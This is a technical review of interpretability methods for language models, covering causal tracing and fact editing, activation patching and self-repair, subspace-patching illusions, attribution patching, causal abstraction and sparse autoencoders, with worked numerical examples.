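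Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing answers a different question from editing, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact as the model runs, while editing requires knowing where a change to the weights would alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. An edit can therefore succeed without changing the place where the model stores the original fact.

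An example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. *KnowledgeDebugger* converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into vocabulary scores after each layer as the model completed "Elon Musk was born in". A word fragment associated with South Africa first entered the top ten candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one fact, but it shows how an edited model can reach its new answer by a different route from the one that produced the old answer.

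Another possibility is that the model spreads each fact over many layers, so that almost any edit changes part of it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still barely helped, raising R² from 0.927 to 0.929, so spreading alone cannot explain the mismatch. They prefer a related idea, that many layers *could* hold a given fact although only some of them do. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 shows that the layer can hold the fact, but is poor evidence that it held the fact before the edit.

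The remaining possibility is that tracing finds the wrong place. Hase and colleagues got the same near-zero correlations when they set activations to zero instead of adding noise and restoring them, so the noise is not the whole explanation. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But the fact that both localisation methods predict edit success poorly does not show that either finds the right layers, and other experiments suggest that tracing results depend a good deal on how the researcher sets up the method.

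### Changing the corruption, the metric and the window

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the choices that go into a trace, beginning with how the prompt is corrupted. A researcher can replace the subject of "The Eiffel Tower is in" with a similar one, giving "The Colosseum is in", instead of adding noise. The model then processes an ordinary sentence with a different answer, Rome.

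They compared adding noise with swapping subjects on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts and restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found. With swapped subjects, the peak was barely noticeable. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise, besides hiding the subject, may make a model's components behave abnormally, because models aren't trained on randomly perturbed word vectors. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had identified attention heads that copy the right name into the answer. On ordinary sentences, these heads gave 58% of their attention to "Mary".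 Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend to "John" in the same way, which is correct for the new sentence. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John".

The researchers then restored a group of earlier heads that direct the copying heads. This fully repaired the answer after a swap but only about half repaired it after noise. With noise alone, they would have underestimated the earlier heads. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, the swap gave a sharper peak than noise did, so noise does not always exaggerate.

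The choice of output measure matters too. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer. An alternative is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one (here, "Paris" minus "Rome"). Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at the last subject token and divided by the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject's name:

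| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token matters more than four times as much as the middle subject tokens by one measure, but less than they do by the other measure with noise.

Peaks look sharper when effects are measured in probability rather than logit difference, partly because the two are not proportional. If only two answers were possible, a logit difference of −4 would give the correct one a probability of 0.02. Restoring an activation that adds 2 to the logit difference would raise this probability to 0.12, while restoring one that adds 4 would raise it to 0.50. The second activation has twice the effect on the logit difference but almost five times the effect on the probability.

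Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In the swapped sentences about John and Mary, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03 on average, so restoring a head could lower it by no more than that. When Zhang and Nanda measured probability, they missed one of two heads known to suppress the right name, but they found both using the logit difference.

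The last choice is how many layers to restore together. Restoring single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL produced only a weak peak at about layer 15. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 adjacent layers at once, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The nonlinear conversion of scores to probabilities could produce such a gap by itself, but restoring layers together usually gave a peak at least 20% higher whichever metric they used. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a block of clean layers keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them, or that the layers carry out some step jointly. In either case, a researcher can't assign a peak found with a ten-layer window to the middle layer, because it comes from restoring all ten.

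They recommend swapping subjects where a suitable substitute exists, measuring logit differences, restoring single layers before trying windows, and corrupting different words in turn. When they corrupted the second "John", they missed most of the three main copying heads, but when they corrupted the first two names, nearly every technique found all three. Corrupting different words traces different information, so one map can't show every component a task depends on.

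### Factual recall in newer models

Most of the early evidence came from GPT-style models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. Restoration helped most at the early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but at early attention layers in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

Their other tests complicate this result. Holding the early MLPs at their corrupted values greatly reduced the effect in GPT and LLaMA, as expected. Doing the same to early attention in the Qwen-based models barely changed it, even at the layer where the effects were most concentrated. Choe and colleagues concluded that this test fails to suppress attention properly, so they instead deleted the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token. The results supported the importance of attention,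 but this second test measures how many of the model's top 50 candidate words are related to the subject, not whether the model gives the right answer. The weak effect of holding attention fixed could also mean that the restoration result overstates attention's role, particularly since the researchers used noise and probability, which Zhang and Nanda advise against.

Work on a different type of model supports a smaller role for attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, some of them diffusion models, which fill in masked words rather than writing from left to right. In all four, the main early site was in the MLPs at the last subject token. Early attention made a secondary contribution in Qwen and in a diffusion model initialized from Qwen's weights. The peak was weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests that they spread recall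 more widely.

The layer differs between models as well. According to *Moir* (2026), the peak among the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B is at layer 4, while Qwen3's moves from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model is trained to follow instructions. Rewording a prompt can move the peak about as far. Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL with three prompts:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
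|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Causal tracing pointed to layer 14 for one wording of a prompt about the Space Needle and layer 18 for another. Benz and colleagues present these as examples rather than a statistical test. Still, if the model stores the tower's location in one place, that place should not depend on the prompt's wording. The trace may instead reflect how the model processes each sentence.

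Despite these problems, researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit, as in *Moir*. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) treats layers with high tracing effects as the main places where a model that takes speech as input stores facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) had already noted that the sites found by patching need not be the best ones to edit, and so tested edits across the layers of Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B from a trace, and also compared eight candidate ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each. Given Hase and colleagues' results, the direct comparison is the better guide when the main goal is for the edits to work.

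### Benchmarks for localisation

If editing and localisation answer different questions, editing is a poor test of localisation, and researchers need another way to tell whether a method has found the right parts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) propose two such tests in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its tasks include the sentences about John and Mary, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

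One track asks methods to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. The benchmark keeps the circuit and replaces everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt, as in Zhang and Nanda's swaps. It then calculates:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is a logit difference, and "empty" means that every component has been replaced. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit scores 0 and the circuit being tested scores 3, then the tested circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark repeats this for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections and measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across all the sizes. A distance of 0 is best, and randomly chosen circuits score about 0.7.

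The most direct method, patching every connection one at a time, did not always give the best results. On the sentences about John and Mary, it scored 0.02 (lower is better) in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, where a method that estimates the effects from gradients scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a circuit they had specified, so they could check the methods' answers. Direct patching ranked the circuit's connections above the others with an AUROC of 0.28, compared with 0.81 for the best method.

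They ran direct patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of this. Direct patching also measures each connection separately. Removing many connections together can have a different effect, for instance if one part of the network takes over when another fails. A causal trace that restores one activation at a time has the same limitation.

The other approach starts from a hypothesis about a variable the model computes. For example, a person adding 17 and 25 carries a 1. If some part of an activation stores the carried digit, replacing that part with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. This is a stricter test than restoring a correct answer, because the intervention has to produce a specific wrong answer.

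The most successful method overall was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations that make such swaps work. On Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the carried digit in addition problems with this method gave the predicted answer 65% of the time at the best layer, compared with 58% for selected coordinates of the activation and 55% for selected SAE latents. On Gemma 2 2B, it scored 35%, below selected coordinates at 43% and SAE latents at 44%. When the swapped variable was the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, its best scores were 84% on Llama and 88% on Gemma. The scores for addition may be low because the methods didn't locate the carried digit well, or because the models don't carry digits as people do.

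*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later competition using the same benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved the circuits, and nonlinear methods substantially improved the locating of variables. But nonlinear methods also raise a problem that Hewitt and Liang identified in probes, because a flexible enough method may learn to produce the right swaps without finding a variable that the model itself uses. Fitting the same method to a network with random weights would help show how much of the gain comes from the method.

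## When does changing an activation give a misleading answer?

A researcher can change an activation, measure the effect correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose two attention heads each copy the key's location to the end of the prompt, and either copy is enough for the model to answer "drawer". Removing one head doesn't change the answer, because the other still supplies the location. A researcher who removed only one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

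### Restoring and removing

Causal tracing would give the opposite impression. It starts from a corrupted run in which neither head carries the location, and restoring either head brings the answer back. If the model instead needs both heads, the results are reversed:

| | Restore one head in a corrupted run | Remove one head from a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Answer returns | Nothing changes |
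| The model needs both heads | Nothing changes | Answer is lost |

Restoring a component tests whether it is enough to recover the answer when the rest of the run is corrupted, while removing it tests whether the network can produce the answer without it. A researcher has to remove two heads at once to discover that they duplicate each other. Even GPT-2 Small, with 144 heads, has 10,296 pairs to test.

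### Self-repair

Removing an earlier part of a network can also change how later parts behave. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let later layers respond.

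The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. It was smaller for most layers and prompts. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. These two responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, caused this compensation, but this model was trained without it.

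In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same phenomenon in single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the correct word's score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. They found some repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

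Some of this repair happens without any later head or MLP changing its output. Before computing its final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new divisor, S′, is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

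If the original score is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of the self-repair they measured.

### Backups and counterweights

Some components seem to act as backups. Earlier research identified eight backups for the three main heads that GPT-2 Small uses to copy the right name in the John and Mary sentences. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's other 141 heads by the effect of removing each one alone, which identified the backups with an AUROC of only 0.60. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the others by how much their importance had grown, raised the AUROC to 0.94. This method requires already knowing which heads to remove first.

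Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair usually happens without any component switching on. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the correct answer's score, and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 2. Removing the first neuron eliminates both effects, so the score falls by 1 instead of 3. The smaller drop looks like repair, but the later neuron, which they call a counterweight, has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there.

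A single removal can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup, so they varied the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers set these neurons to various levels and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict:

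E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal values, −1 when they have their values from a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 when they are halfway between the two. "Own" is what the later unit contributes independently of the core, and γ is its response to the core. If γ is negative, the later unit is a counterweight to the core. A backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would give a flat line followed by a rise.

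Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three levels predicted the contributions at two levels in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). This is good evidence against a sharp switch in these units, though other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. The researchers had chosen units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the networks. On the John and Mary sentences, seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

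Components also often oppose each other in an unmodified network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, layers in roughly the first two-thirds of the network partly reversed the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution instead. They caution that this response may come from a separate repair mechanism, since removal puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use.

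Backups and counterweights lead to different accounts of how a network works, but in a removal experiment both make the removed component look less important than it was in the ordinary run.

### Patching along one direction

Patching can also produce the opposite error, a large effect from something the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction rather than a whole component. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is:

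h_patched = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v

This sets the activation's component along v to match the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the model's output is equal to the second. The original activation is (1, 0) and the source is (−1, 0), so both runs output 0. Replacing the whole activation gives (−1, 0), and the output is still 0. Now patch only along v = (1, 1)/√2. The original extends 1/√2 along v and the source −1/√2, a difference of −√2. The patch therefore adds −√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, −1), which gives:

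(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The output changes to −1, although the second coordinate was 0 in both original runs. The first coordinate differs between the runs but does not affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call the second dormant because it can affect the output but doesn't vary in normal use. The diagonal direction combines the two, so a difference in the first coordinate produces a change in the second.

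Transformers have plenty of room for such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons and projects their activations down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode which name came first in the John and Mary sentences. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. They also searched the residual stream at the same layer. In the results below, a reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average:

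| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Patching one direction in the MLP nearly halved the preference for the right name, while patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect, as the two-coordinate example would predict. In that example, removing v's first coordinate leaves (0, 1). The two runs don't differ along that direction, so the patch does nothing. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar test (127.5%), and patching the whole stream also worked.

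The same mathematics may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing did not find them. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to a weight edit like ROME's. An edit can therefore change the answer through a dormant direction at a layer that never stored the fact.

### The dispute over "illusions"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations can vary in directions that the next step doesn't use, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

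Wu and colleagues' main example is a small network introduced by Makelov and colleagues. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, so patching it should count as a success. With an original input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along (0, 0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 5. Without its disconnected part, this direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along it gives an output of 1.8. The test would therefore reject a direction that both groups accept.

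However, the figure of 1.8 depends on using the shortened vector as it is, whereas the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden values and the output is 5, so the direction passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example it removes the objection. The direction that Makelov and colleagues had constructed as an illusion also passes the rescaled test, so the example can't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden values swaps the directions' roles.

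Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. In their view, a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. The other measure, the drop in the model's preference for the right name, can be large even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the model still gives that name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to this signal, so one that removes half the preference still matters. In a separate experiment on facts, they had fitted each direction to a single pair and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this shows only that some direction can make the model return the source's answer. They recommend fitting on many examples and testing on others.

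Both groups found that a direction in the residual stream worked well and the one in the MLP changed few answers, but they disagree about what a successful patch shows. It shows that moving the activation along that direction can control the output. Showing that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs takes more evidence, and if patching the whole component has no effect, that is evidence against it. The whole-component patch could also have no effect because two directions the model regularly uses cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many MLPs contain such pairs.

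### Estimating patches from gradients

Direct patching is slow because each component needs a separate run. Testing every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take 458,752 runs for one token position. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each activation changes:

estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − old activation)

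Attribution patching gives an exact estimate only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output is a³, where a is the activation, and a patch changes a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient at 1 is 3, so attribution patching gives 3 × 1 = 3, less than half the true effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a correction for how the gradient itself changes along the way:

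corrected effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, δ is the change in the activation, and H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes. For a³ the correction is ½ × 6 × 1² = 3, which raises the estimate to 6. Splitting the patch into two steps and correcting each gives 6.75, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.25. This is consistent with their result that the error bound shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

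They tested the method on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, taking direct patching as the correct answer. These are the average errors on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, John and Mary | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
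| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M because the patches there were too large for a single step. Five steps brought the error below that of ordinary attribution patching, but needed ten backward passes per head and prompt instead of one. Large errors remained on factual questions even after five steps.

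Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Correcting only for the curve of the patched neuron's own activation function made the estimates far worse, with errors above 750%. A high ratio of the full correction to the original estimate is a warning sign. In the a³ example, this ratio is 3/3 = 1. One GPT-2 head with a ratio of 1.32 ranked 7th by direct patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

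On Pythia-410M, flagging every ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Researchers could use the ratio to decide which components to patch directly. But even a perfect estimate would only match the result of direct patching, which misses a head that has a working duplicate.

### Mappings that are too flexible

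Distributed alignment search is part of a framework called causal abstraction, which tests whether an algorithm describes what a network does. For the John and Mary sentences, the algorithm might find which name is repeated and then return the other one. A researcher maps each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, then changes a variable and the matching part of the activations. If the algorithm and the network consistently give the same answer after these changes, the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

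Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. They also found maps that aligned an algorithm with language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing about the task.

A flexible enough map between activations and an algorithm's variables can act roughly like a lookup table. Different prompts nearly always produce different activations, so the map can assign each activation the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that prompt. When the researcher changes that value, the map can select whatever activation makes the network give the required answer, and the researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network.

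Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to a set of directions. A linear map is far less able to memorise prompts, so success on new prompts is informative again. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may follow a different algorithm or may encode the right variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that, without an assumption about how models encode information, there is no principled way to trade off complexity against accuracy.

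*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly nonlinear representations, but that no case was known in which a pretrained large language model encoded a causal variable nonlinearly. Using a linear method does not guarantee a reliable answer, since Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction in GPT-2 with one. Tests on new prompts and on networks with random weights help rule out the possibility that the map from activations to variables, rather than the network, performs the computation. Researchers must also decide which changes to the activations to allow, because a patch can create a state that no ordinary input produces.

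### Activations outside their normal range

The activation (0, −1) in the two-coordinate example was such a state, since the second coordinate was zero in both runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often produce unusual activations in practice. It tested patches along the difference between two averages, reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differed from each other. These methods can still produce the expected behaviour, so a successful patch doesn't show that the activations were normal.

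Even simple removal can go much further than a researcher intends. The scale that Ahmad and colleagues used for their core neurons shows by how much. If a neuron's normal value is a, and m is the midpoint between that and its value on the opposite statement, then setting it to v corresponds to:

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, so the midpoint is 5. Setting it to 5 gives λ = 0 and removes the difference between the statements, while setting it to 4 gives λ = −1, a complete swap. Researchers often set a neuron to zero to remove its signal, but here that gives λ = (0 − 5)/(6 − 5) = −5, which reverses the signal at five times its normal strength. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over a dataset is safer only if that average is near the midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight-line relationship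 broke down beyond −1, so a result at −5 is a poor guide to what the neuron does in ordinary runs.

Setting a whole head's output to zero can also interfere with the rescaling of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in Pythia-160M reduced the divisor used in this rescaling on every token where the head mattered most. Replacing the head's output with its output from unrelated text reduced the divisor on 90.66% of those tokens. Zeroing another head in the last layer could raise the correct word's score even though the head had been supporting that word.

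Researchers can check whether a patch is giving a misleading answer by measuring how far it moves the activations and comparing its effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did both while studying how Gemma 3 states its confidence in an answer. The patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths stayed within the range seen in normal trials. Patching one token position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position recovered none (−1.4%), although both patches shifted the activations by about the same amount.

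That comparison is good evidence that general disruption isn't the cause. It is weaker evidence against a dormant direction, because a small movement along a direction that hardly ever varies can change the output while barely affecting the similarity of the whole vector.

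## What does recording activations in bulk find, and what does it miss?

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main tool for searching a broad recording without choosing a concept first. It finds concepts that nobody was looking for, but the usual scores make its results look more reliable than they are.

### The size of a recording

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 values per token at each layer. That makes 131,072 values per token, which take up 0.26 MB at two bytes each. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. Saving one layer's residual stream for that many tokens of Llama activations would take about 4 TB, and saving every layer's would take about 131 TB. The MLP neuron activations would add 459 TB.

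The largest public projects have recorded far more than this. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. In the two smaller models, they recorded activations at three places in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. At four bytes per value, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one of these places in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 TiB (110 TB). The whole project saved about 20 PiB (22,500 TB), which Google DeepMind (2024) compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. It also used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. It produced over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million units in total, though many of these units probably overlap.

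The successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. Building it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first version. The team has nevertheless given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, according to its post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

Researchers keep such large files because they often want to train several SAEs on the same activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs less than a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them. But a researcher who needs only one SAE doesn't have to store anything for long. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) streamed text through a model, used each selected activation once and then replaced it with a new one.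 Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single GPU for each SAE. A small research group can therefore search one layer, though covering a whole model still takes the resources of a large company.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector, h, from a few active units in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list, z, whose entries are the latents. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so many latents are inactive on any given token. The second step, the decoder, has a direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results to get ĥ, the reconstruction. Gemma Scope's SAEs have between 16,384 and about a million latents.

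Training adjusts both steps to minimise:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, and none would need to represent anything specific.

Suppose h is (3, 4), and the decoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reproduce h exactly by setting the first two latents to 3 and 4, or by setting the third to 5. The latent values add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the sparsity penalty favours the third latent. The training objective doesn't measure which description the model itself uses. If the model treats the first two directions as separate features that happen to occur together here, the penalty has led the SAE to the wrong description.

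Newer designs limit the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the K largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of activations, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training. Matryoshka SAEs use nested groups of latents and train each group, even the smallest, to reconstruct the activation on its own.

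### Labelling the latents

A trained SAE provides only numbers, so to find out what a latent stands for, a researcher collects the texts on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually have a language model do this. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such texts for each latent and asked for a short description. They then gave the description to a second copy of the model, which predicted whether the latent would be active on each of 100 other texts. Half of these texts activated the latent, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

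Labels written in one attempt can miss the main pattern. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a latent in Gemma 2 whose first label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. Their system tested this label by writing new texts that should activate the latent and others that should not. The tests showed that the latent's activation depended mostly on informal French. For another latent, the tests did not identify a single meaning, since a label about code and equations did about as well as one about medical research.

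Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also report that when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels, a revised label ranked first for 79% of latents. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. The French example is more convincing than the 79% figure because the tests found a specific mistake.

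### Latents that nobody requested

The main attraction of a broad search is that it can find concepts a researcher would be unlikely to probe for, such as the French latent's informal French in discussions of broken computers. Early SAEs on small transformers found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Gemma Scope 2 includes one that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

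A search for a broad concept can also return something more specific. When a user of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system asked for latents related to Spanish, one result was a latent that activated on Spanish verb forms that express desire.

Google DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucinations and on identifying secret information in a model. Recording activations in bulk suits the search for secrets because an investigator may suspect that a model contains secret information without knowing what labels to give a probe.

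These labels don't show that the model uses the latents. Switching latents on can show that they change the model's output, but not that the model relies on them in ordinary conversations. Patching along a single direction has the same limitation. In an illustration for Gemma Scope 2, activating a set of pirate latents changes the model's reply about its personal preferences from a standard disclaimer to enthusiasm for plunder.

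### Known features, mostly missed

Researchers have no list of a language model's real features to check an SAE's latents against, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and produced each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs had the advantage of settings that matched the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They had 32 latents per dimension, as many SAEs for real models do, whereas earlier artificial tests typically used about two.

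They measured the quality of the reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0. The recovery measure compares each true feature with the SAE latent closest to it in direction.

In the first version of the test, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them.

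In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three each recovered only 7 to 9%, or roughly 220 to 290 features.

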